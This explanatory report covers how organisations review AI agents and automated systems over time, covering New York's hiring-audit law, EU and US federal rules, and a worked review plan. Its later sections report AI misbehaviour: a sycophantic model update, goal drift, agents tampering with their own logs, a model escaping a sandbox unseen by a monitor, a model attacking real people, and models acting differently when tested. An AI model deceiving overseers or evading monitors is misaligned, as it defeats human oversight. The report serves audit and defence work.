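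*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, though it could have asked employers directly, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies.

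If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about one in 17. The auditors did not establish that all 17 were real, and 32 companies are too few to give a reliable rate for the city. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so the difference in what they found comes from how they conducted their reviews.

Two complaints in two years is also weak evidence that employers comply, because candidates often don't know that software screened them. They are supposed to learn this from the employer's notice, but an employer that ignores the law will probably not send one. The candidates with the most reason to complain are therefore the least likely to know they have a reason. Complaints may also fail to reach the department. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not get there.

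The fines look large enough to matter to an employer that expects to pay them. They are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe up to $500 + 249 × $1,500 = $374,000. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would pay for one if it thought its chance of the full fine was above about 5%. With so few complaints and such superficial checks, many employers could reasonably guess that their chance was lower.

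### European and US federal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to review high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or grade exams.

A provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use it to check whether the system still meets the law's requirements. This monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the system's risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them.

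A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee it. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies.

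The Act sets no interval for this monitoring. A deployer's duty also depends on the instructions it receives, so vague instructions will lead to vague monitoring. Deployers need to keep the system's logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. Someone who reviewed a system once a year could find that the logs from the first half of the year had been deleted.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers agreed to it in 2026. The dates are now December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products.

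Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption spares companies from reworking old products, but it rests on the assumption that a system's risk stays the same if nobody changes the system. The hospital models that lost accuracy without anyone editing them are a good reason to doubt this.

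US federal agencies have had monitoring duties for longer, and these have become looser. Memorandum M-24-10, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in March 2024, required human review at least once a year, and after significant changes, for AI that affected rights or safety. Its replacement, M-25-21 of April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, and carry out "periodic human review" where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or its surroundings, but the new memorandum sets no minimum frequency for human review.

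Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, so much of the enforcement is internal unless OMB or an inspector general steps in.

### What an outsider could detect

Whether outsiders would find out that an organization missed a review depends on how the duty is designed. The table compares the designs from the viewpoints of a member of the public, who sees only what is published, and an examiner, who can demand internal records.

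| Design | Example | What the public could detect | What an examiner could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The 2011 bank guidance | Nothing | Any late review, from a list of models and dates |
| Risk-based duty | The 2026 bank guidance, the EU's monitoring duties | Nothing | A late review, but only after deciding when it was due |
| Published record | New York City's bias audits | An old audit, but not one that never took place | Both, if the examiner finds out who uses the tools |
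| Approval that expires | Some EU certificates | An expired approval, if the expiry date is public | Any system still running after its approval expired |

The New York law requires both a published record and a fixed interval between audits, so the public can tell when an audit is overdue. Perversely, an employer that published an audit in 2024 and never repeated it is easier to catch than one that never published anything. The first has left dated evidence on its own website, while the second looks the same as an employer that uses no tool. A public register of employers that use covered tools would fix this, because anyone could compare it with the published audits.

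US agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which helps the public learn what exists. For the public to spot missed reviews, each entry would also need the date of the last human review and the deadline for the next one.

Expiry works differently because the organization has to act to keep the system running. The AI Act uses it for high-risk systems that an independent body has certified. Certificates last at most four years for systems in the listed uses and five for products, and can be extended only after a new assessment. The EU's public database is supposed to show the expiry date, except for police, migration and border systems, which go in a section closed to the public. But providers of most systems in the listed uses, including hiring and credit, assess their own systems and need no certificate that could expire.

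An expiry date also shows only that someone renewed the approval. If stopping the system would be costly, managers will be under pressure to renew the approval whatever the reviewer finds. Four years is also a long time for an AI system to run on one approval. None of the four designs lets the public judge whether a review was thorough.

### The dispute over fixed intervals

The best argument against fixed intervals is that they spend effort on harmless systems. A bank with 1,000 models, of which 200 could cause serious losses, would need 1,000 reviews a year to review every model annually. If it reviewed the 800 minor models every three years instead, they would take about 267 reviews a year. The same staff could use the remaining 733 to review each important model about every three months. Calculating an interval from a system's costs and fault rate, as described earlier, also gives different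 systems different intervals.

Staff may also come to treat the required minimum of one review a year as enough, even for an AI agent whose supplier updates its model every two months.

Defenders of fixed intervals can reply that the bank might simply do fewer reviews. It could review the 800 minor models every three years and the others every year, cutting the total from 1,000 reviews a year to 467. It would call this a risk-based approach, as would a bank that moved the effort to its other models. The people who decide which models are minor may also have to pay for the reviews, which gives them a reason to classify more models as minor. A misclassified model could go unexamined for years, whereas under a yearly rule a reviewer would at least see it.

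A flexible duty is also much easier to let lapse. Nobody has to decide to abandon it, because each postponement can seem reasonable at the time, and an examiner who objects has to argue about risk instead of showing that a deadline has passed. New York's experience shows that a fixed interval doesn't prevent this if nobody checks. But compliance with a fixed interval takes little work to check, which matters when a regulator has few staff.

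There is little direct evidence on which kind of duty leads to better reviews. The change in bank guidance offers a way to find out, because banks that followed the old text should have dated records of reviews from before April 2026. Examiners could track the same models for a few years and record how often banks review them, how many faults the reviews find, and whether banks spend the time they save on minor models reviewing the important ones.

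Until someone does this, a combination seems better than either extreme. The organization would set a review interval for each system based on its risk, up to a legal maximum of perhaps three years, and record the next review date and the reasons for it. It would send the regulator these dates, and a new record whenever it postponed a review. A minor model could then legally go three years without review, and an examiner could still count late reviews without first deciding how risky each system is.

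## How an AI agent changes after approval

US bank regulators left AI agents out of their 2026 guidance because the technology is new and changes quickly. Individual agents also change, sometimes without anyone in the organization modifying them.

Suppose an online retailer approves an AI agent to handle customers' complaints. In January, staff run it on 300 old complaints, compare its decisions with what people did at the time, and allow it to read orders, reply by email and issue refunds of up to $100. The agent uses a model rented from an AI company. The retailer adds written instructions, tools for tasks such as looking up an order, a store of notes from earlier conversations, and an account for the agent to log in with.

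### What can change, and who would know

| What changes | Who changes it | Would the retailer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The AI company | Yes, if it retires the old version; perhaps not, if it updates the model under the same name |
| Instructions | Customer-service managers | The person editing them knows, but the people who approved the agent may not |
| Tools and connected data | Developers, software suppliers, anyone who edits the help pages | Usually for a new tool, rarely for an edited page |
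| Stored memory | The agent, as it saves notes | Only if someone reads the notes |
| Account | IT administrators | Only if someone compares its permissions with the approved ones |
| Tasks | Customers and staff | Only if someone reads a sample of requests |

The retailer's software names a model in each request to the AI company. Some names always refer to the same version, while others refer to the latest one. A fixed version is safer, but only until the AI company retires it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains that AI companies retire old models on published schedules, and customers then have to move to a newer one or lose access. Even then, the people who approved the agent might not hear that the model has changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control would miss a supplier's release, because the organization doesn't make the change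 itself.

Developers may never review changes to an agent's instructions, because the instructions are ordinary writing rather than code. For example, a manager might add a line before Christmas telling the agent to be generous with anyone who has waited more than a week, which could double the refunds.

The agent's behaviour also changes when the information it relies on changes. If the marketing department changes the deadline on the returns page from 30 days to 60, the agent will start refunding older orders, whether the change was deliberate or a typing mistake.

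Memory is harder to check because nobody edits it on purpose. A customer might falsely claim that a manager once promised them free replacements for life, and the agent might save this as a fact. The agent would then start later conversations with that customer from false information, and a test on a fresh copy of the agent wouldn't reveal the error.

The tasks can change while the agent stays the same. Staff who like its replies might start forwarding it complaints about injuries from faulty products, even though the 300 test cases included no such complaints. A dashboard would show only that the agent was answering more emails.

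### How permissions grow

An agent that logs in with someone else's account gets that account's permissions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 52% of respondents named an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a piece of software), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated agent identity, and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could give several answers.

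If a supervisor connects the retailer's agent through their own login, the agent can approve any refund the supervisor can. When the supervisor moves to a job with a $5,000 limit, the agent's limit rises too, even though nobody decided that it should.

Developers tend to add tools one at a time, and each can seem harmless. A developer might let the agent, which already uses email, search all customers' addresses so that it can correct delivery mistakes. A fraudster could then email the agent and trick it into sending back someone else's address. Neither tool creates this risk alone. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* tools, so three tools form 3 pairs but ten form 45. Someone who approves the tenth tool by itself leaves nine new pairs unexamined. Most will be harmless, but reviewers can't tell which ones without checking them.

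*New Cequence & EMA Research*, Cequence Security's announcement of a 2026 survey of 202 IT and security leaders, reports that 14% of organizations let agents connect to outside tools without restriction through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Among organizations that limit agents to an approved list, 49% have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list. Asking users to approve each connection may not help much either, because users of coding agents readily approve prompts.

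Permissions can also grow when agents pass work to each other. The complaints agent can't change a customer's bank details, but it might be able to ask a finance agent that can. If the finance agent accepts any request from inside the company, the complaints agent effectively has both sets of permissions. A manager recertifying the complaints agent's account would see only the permissions assigned to that account. To find out what the agent can do, a reviewer has to check every agent it can reach, directly or through others. If each agent can pass work to three others, three handovers can reach as many as 39 agents (3 + 9 + 27).

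### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI gives no measurement of how large the change was.

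OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The update combined several changes, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem together.

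A business using ChatGPT would have had little warning, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. OpenAI has since promised to tell users about subtle updates too. A reviewer who tested ChatGPT on April 23 and again on April 30 would probably have seen little difference, even though the model had changed twice in between. GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so a yearly review would have had to cover all of them at once.

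The withdrawn update was to ChatGPT. A company whose agent used a fixed version of the model might not have received it.

### Measured changes between versions

A 2023 comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 provided early evidence that updates change behaviour, with large changes on several tasks. Newer studies cover models that organizations have used more recently, and some repeat each question many times to separate real changes from chance.

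Xu and Wu ran 900 test questions 50 times each on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. On 300 prompts that test how precisely a model follows instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4, but while 34 prompts got reliably better, 25 got reliably worse. If the retailer's most important task resembled one of those 25, the higher average would be misleading.

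On the same prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but a program that expects replies in an exact format could stop working. Xu and Wu's study probably overstates how much would change on routine tasks, because they chose tests that the models often passed on some attempts and failed on others.

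The tests in Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* are closer to the retailer's situation. Toloka, which runs its own ranking of AI agents, gave agents 711 business tasks in areas such as airlines and logistics. The agents had to read company policy, use tools and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka ran each task five times.

At the same reasoning setting, agents succeeded 65.7% of the time with GPT-5.5, 62.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57.0% with GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the same family. The newer agents often found the right information and then did more than the task required. The share of runs that left extra records in the database, which for the retailer could mean a second refund, rose from about 7% to between 10% and 12%.

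The retailer would not have predicted this decline from public tests, since Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight that Toloka compared. Such declines may be unusual, though, because the other 11 upgrades Toloka examined all improved results. Toloka also couldn't rule out that something else in OpenAI's service had changed, because it tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July.

The retailer would probably miss a decline of this size if it simply repeated its January test. If the success rates are *p*₁ with the old version and *p*₂ with the new one, and staff test each on *n* different complaints, the standard error of the difference is:

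√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*)

With Toloka's figures for GPT-5.5 and Sol and 300 complaints, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.7-point fall. The retailer would need about 1,350 complaints per version for the fall to equal two standard errors. It would need fewer if it ran the same complaints several times through both versions, as Toloka did with its tasks.

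A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. It compared its October 2025 results with an earlier project's August results for the same 14 opening prompts, each of which began a 20-turn conversation. In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user. In October, it showed roughly ten times as much positive behaviour as negative.

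GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months, so a difference in testing methods probably doesn't explain the reversal. The change was an improvement, but anyone who had approved or rejected the model in August would have relied on behaviour that had changed by October. The model's name does include "latest", which gives some warning that it may change.

A single changed answer is much weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the supplier had silently changed its infrastructure. But a model that fails a test one time in ten would pass one day and fail the next 9% of the time, even if nothing had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026)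 measures how much results differ by chance by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model.

Kaplan also found that switching on a model's reasoning can hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests or seek more access than a task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

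Companies sometimes reduce how much a model reasons to save time and money, so the retailer could expose a hidden problem by changing a setting that seems to affect only cost. Kaplan caused the harmful change deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often suppliers' updates do this. The software around a model can also affect its behavior. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that contradicted a project's documentation and found that the same model could respond differently in different software.

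### Agents over long runs

An agent might also depart from its instructions during a long task, even if no one has updated it. *Technical Report* (2025) measured this "goal drift" over records of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). All the agents it evaluated tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to pursue other goals.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) report in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models are better at keeping to their assigned goal. They told agents to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. If an agent has invested all its money, its drift score is the share in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models scored at or very near zero.

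The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record of 30 steps and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift and made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. This matters when the retailer replaces its model but keeps the old conversations and notes, or when one agent hands an unfinished case to another. A new model could pass every test with a clean history and still continue its predecessor's drift when given the old record.

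In another experiment, the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions halfway through to reverse its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. If the retailer tightened its refund policy, an agent midway through a long case could therefore keep applying the old policy, even though anyone reading its instructions would see the new one. All these models are now at least a year old. A similar experiment with hospital patients also suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the task.

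*Agent Drift* (2026) gives a more precise figure, a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. But this figure comes from a simulation, not from agents in use, so the retailer can't use it to decide when to schedule a review.

### What organizations say they know and check

Several 2026 surveys asked organizations how well they oversee their agents. The companies that funded the surveys generally sell products for controlling agents and benefit from alarming results, so the exact questions matter.

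Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for Baron's survey and helped write the questions. When asked how often they rotated or refreshed agents' credentials, 33% of respondents were unsure and 9% said rarely or never. Some of the unsure respondents may have had no agents, since 18% of the sample reported using none. According to Baron's summary, 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the detailed results, 32% could do so "very clearly". The 68% is everyone else, and probably includes some who could do so fairly well.

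A random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. But the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) appears to recruit volunteers, so its respondents may not be typical. *Managing Access and Risk in AI-Enabled Environments*, its invitation to a survey on agents, offered participants a chance to win gift cards. People who already worry about agents might be more likely to respond.

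Another survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), found that 82% of enterprises had discovered at least one AI agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT staff did not previously know about. The headline of the April announcement was broader, stating that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The survey collected 418 responses in January. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

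Agents that have been found are no longer unknown, and an organization that searches carefully will find more of them than one that never looks. Still, 68% of respondents said they had high visibility into their agents, while 82% had recently found agents they had missed. At least half of the sample (68% + 82% − 100%) must therefore be in both groups. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

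The research firm Enterprise Management Associates carried out a survey for Cequence, which sells security software for agents. The 202 respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. According to TechInformed, 34% said they evaluated authorization when an agent attempted a specific action, 38% said they relied on periodic policy reviews, and 21% said they relied on standing permissions.

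The 34% that check an agent's actions as they happen are not necessarily reviewing the agent properly. A check might only compare an $80 refund with the $100 limit and allow it. Like a clerk's approval of a single refund, that is not a review of the agent. The 38% with periodic reviews may come closer to reviewing the agent, though "periodic" could mean every month or every three years.

Respondents' confidence is not good evidence of what they check. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of the EMA sample were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 32.7% said they limited agents to the access required for the task, and 7.9% said they gave agents broad access that was rarely or never reviewed.

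Survey answers also depend on how demanding the question is. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives, and Strata's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026) reports figures from another CSA survey. Okta and Strata both sell identity products. Four surveys give very different impressions of whether organizations know which agents they have.

| Source | What respondents said | Share |
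|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | They have high visibility into their agents | 68% |
| TechInformed, on the EMA survey | They have an automated, central inventory of all agents | At most 53% |
| Okta | They are confident they can identify all their agents | 47% |
| Strata | They keep a real-time inventory of active agents | 21% |

The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole range. But a manager who wants to know whether the organization has a list of its agents should ask to see it.

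None of these surveys followed the same agents over time, so they can't measure review decay. No organization appears to have published records of how often it reviewed the same group of agents as they aged, or of how the agents' models, instructions, tools, memory, accounts and tasks changed between reviews.

Many agents are also too new to have a long record. SecureWorld reports that most organizations in the EMA survey had run agents in production for less than two years. Even recent history can be hard to recover, since 46% of the surveyed organizations could not easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the past 30 days.

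## A review plan for an AI agent, worked through

There is no long record of agent reviews to learn from, so anyone planning reviews for an AI agent has to rely on experience with scripts, bots and prediction models. What organizations have learned about the people around those systems applies to agents almost unchanged, but their lessons about the software apply less well.

### What carries over from older automation

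With agents, as with scripts, owners change jobs, temporary permissions outlast their purpose, and managers can't see the failures that reviews prevent. Access may even build up faster with agents, because they can use people's accounts.

AI agents differ from other automated systems most in how much they leave for a reviewer to read. A script may record only that it ran, while an agent's log can include every step it took and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Other AI systems can read these logs with little human effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during hacking tests. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. People spending two minutes on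 each flagged transcript would have needed about 307,000 hours, or roughly 150 working years.

The large scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out a set containing one of the four. Anthropic noticed this only while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Making transcripts easier to read doesn't help if some are missing from the list of records to review, which was also the problem with forgotten scripts.

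Logs are also less trustworthy if the agent can alter them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do, and argues that companies should protect the software that records their actions as carefully as any other security system. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own run records. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully altered their reasoning. Ordinary scripts don't try to tamper with their records, so we can't use the older evidence to estimate how often agents will.

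The older methods are weakest when a supplier can change the agent without its user doing anything. An auditor can confirm that an ordinary program hasn't changed, but a company that rents its agent's model often can't confirm this for the agent. It therefore needs fresh evidence from live work even in months when its own staff changed nothing.

### The plan

Suppose that on January 1 a company approves an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. The agent takes 4,000 actions a month, each a decision to pay, query or reject one invoice.

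| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, orders and suppliers' bank details; email suppliers; pay up to $10,000 per invoice and $300,000 a day |
| Expiry date | June 30. After that the agent can only prepare payments for a person to release, until the owner and an internal auditor renew its approval |
| Review triggers | A new model version, edited instructions, a new tool or permission, a new type of invoice, a new owner |
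| Monthly sample | The auditor picks 300 actions at random, and someone outside the owner's team checks them against orders, delivery notes and bank records |
| Separate checks | A person checks every payment above $10,000, and the first payment to any new bank account, before the money leaves |
| Conditions for suspension | A payment to an account not on file; eight or more errors in a monthly sample; an attempt to get round a limit; a day of missing logs; a sample still unfinished on the 15th of the next month |

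The company should set the payment limits in its banking software. If they appear only in the agent's written instructions, a new model might not follow them, or a manager might edit them without telling anyone. Each trigger starts a check of what changed, and the full review comes before the expiry date.

The plan suspends the agent over an unfinished sample, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. A missed review would then interrupt people's work within weeks, and somebody would complain. By contrast, the US General Services Administration went almost three years without its required bot reviews, and the bots kept running.

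Any clerk in accounts payable should be able to suspend the agent, and staff should practise doing it twice a year. They also need to keep paying some invoices by hand, or nobody will remember how when the agent is off.

### How many actions to check

If a share *p* of actions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1%, a sample of 300 gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. At two minutes each, checking them takes ten hours.

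The formula treats each pick as independent. Sampling without picking the same action twice does slightly better, and the difference matters when errors are rare. The table accounts for this difference.

| Wrong actions among 4,000 | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1%) | 96% | 290 | 10 hours |
| 20 (0.5%) | 79% | 560 | 19 hours |
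| 4 (0.1%) | 27% | 2,110 | 70 hours |
| 1 (0.025%) | 7.5% | 3,800 | 127 hours |

These figures also assume that the checker recognizes every error. A checker who recognizes 80% of them would need about 370 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one when the error rate is 1%. Planting faults can show what share of them the checker misses.

The owner can't estimate the error rate well from a single error in the sample. Even three errors in 300 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the plan sets the threshold for suspending the agent at eight. If the true rate is 1%, the sample will contain eight or more errors in only about one month in 80, compared with about nine months in ten if the rate rises to 4%. If the rate rises to 2%, the sample will reach eight in only about a quarter of months, so the owner should also keep a running total of errors across months.

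### Rare and expensive errors

Random sampling gives every action the same chance of review, though some mistakes cost thousands of times more than others. Suppose that the agent makes 40 errors a month that cost $25 each to fix, and that it also pays one forged invoice for $60,000 every month. A sample of 300 actions will almost certainly include one of the $25 errors, but it has only a 7.5% chance of including that month's forgery. Reviewers would take about 13 months on average to find a forgery, and by then the company would have lost about $800,000.

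A larger sample takes many more hours to review, as the last row of the table shows. Checking the large payments separately adds far fewer. If 60 invoices a month are for more than $10,000, a random sample will include only four or five of them. A person can check all 60 in ten hours, at ten minutes each. This doubles the monthly work to 20 hours but covers every payment that could cause a loss of this size.

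A fraudster who learns the limit can send seven invoices for $9,000 instead. The check on new bank accounts should catch most of these, because the money has to go to an account the company hasn't paid before. It won't catch a dishonest supplier already on file, so the owner could also compare each supplier's monthly total with its usual level.

### AI reviewers

If a clerk's hour costs $60, each two-minute check costs $2 and the monthly sample costs $600. If an AI reviewer cost two cents per action, it could read all 4,000 actions for $80.

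Cheaper reviews should also happen more often. The formula for the best interval implies that a review that costs a hundredth as much should happen ten times as often. In the earlier example, that means about every 23 days instead of every 7.6 months.

That calculation assumes that the AI finds every fault. Suppose it can never detect one kind of fault, which makes up a tenth of the total. In the example, such a fault arises once in 20 years on average, and the best interval between $2,000 human reviews for it is two years. The AI and human reviews together would cost about $2,600 a year, compared with $6,300 for human reviews alone. So AI reviewers can make human reviews much rarer, but without any human reviews, the faults the AI can't detect would remain indefinitely.

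Using one AI agent to monitor another is already typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), but the monitors' accuracy is hard to measure. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one retired monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test cases. A supplier who quotes a single accuracy figure should therefore explain how the test cases were produced.

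Accuracy can also change when the rules change. Gomes and McPeak report that when Cursor built the classifier that checks its coding agents' actions, it had to relabel its test cases whenever it changed the policy. Cursor also ran the same case repeatedly. If the classifier allowed it six times and blocked it four, the instructions were usually too vague. The invoice company could relabel its test cases and run them repeatedly with little effort.

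Newer AI agents may be getting better at evading the AI reviewers that watch them. In one AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

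Reading the reasoning helps less if the model doesn't need to write it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Most of this evidence concerns deliberate evasion, but an invoice agent is more likely to make honest mistakes, which it has no reason to hide.

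An AI reviewer can still miss honest mistakes that it would make itself. Suppose the agent makes 40 errors in a month and the reviewer catches 80% of them, so eight get through. Then suppose half the errors come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, such as taking a credit note for a bill. The reviewer misses all 20 of those and four of the others, so 24 get through and it catches only 40%. If staff test the reviewer with faults they invented, it may still score 80%, because those faults don't include the shared misreading.

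Using a reviewer from a different company should reduce the overlap but won't always remove it. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that such people were simulated. They found similar results in models from other providers, so a reviewer built on one of those models might accept the same unfounded reasoning.

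Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits an AI auditor, and favour treating audits as statistical estimates with a stated uncertainty. The monthly sample of 300 actions makes this possible. The person who checks the sample should do so before seeing the AI reviewer's verdicts, and then compare the two. At a 1% error rate, the samples would contain only about 36 errors a year. If the AI reviewer caught 29 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, which is a rough estimate but one based on the agent's real errors.

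A second AI could review the first, but the two may make the same errors. At some point a person has to look at a record that no AI system wrote, such as a bank statement or a signed delivery note.

### When a model suspects a test

A company might also plan to give its agent the same set of test invoices every quarter. The agent could behave differently if its model suspects they are tests. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Changing supplier may not avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

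A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

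Other tests have measured a change, with conflicting results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a setting that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The result is tentative because it comes from a single setting and a few days' work.

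*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong explanation made its results worse.

Scheduled tests could therefore make an agent look either better or worse than it is. They are still useful for comparing two model versions, though a new version may be quicker to spot a test. Random samples of real payments avoid most of this problem, because the auditor chooses them after the agent has acted.

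When staff do need a test, they can copy a real invoice, change one detail, put it in the normal queue and have the banking software block the payment at the last step. They should compare the agent's error rate on these tests with its rate on live work. If the agent got one of 300 test invoices wrong and nine of 300 real ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50, so the owner should trust the live figure.

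### An outside review of Anthropic

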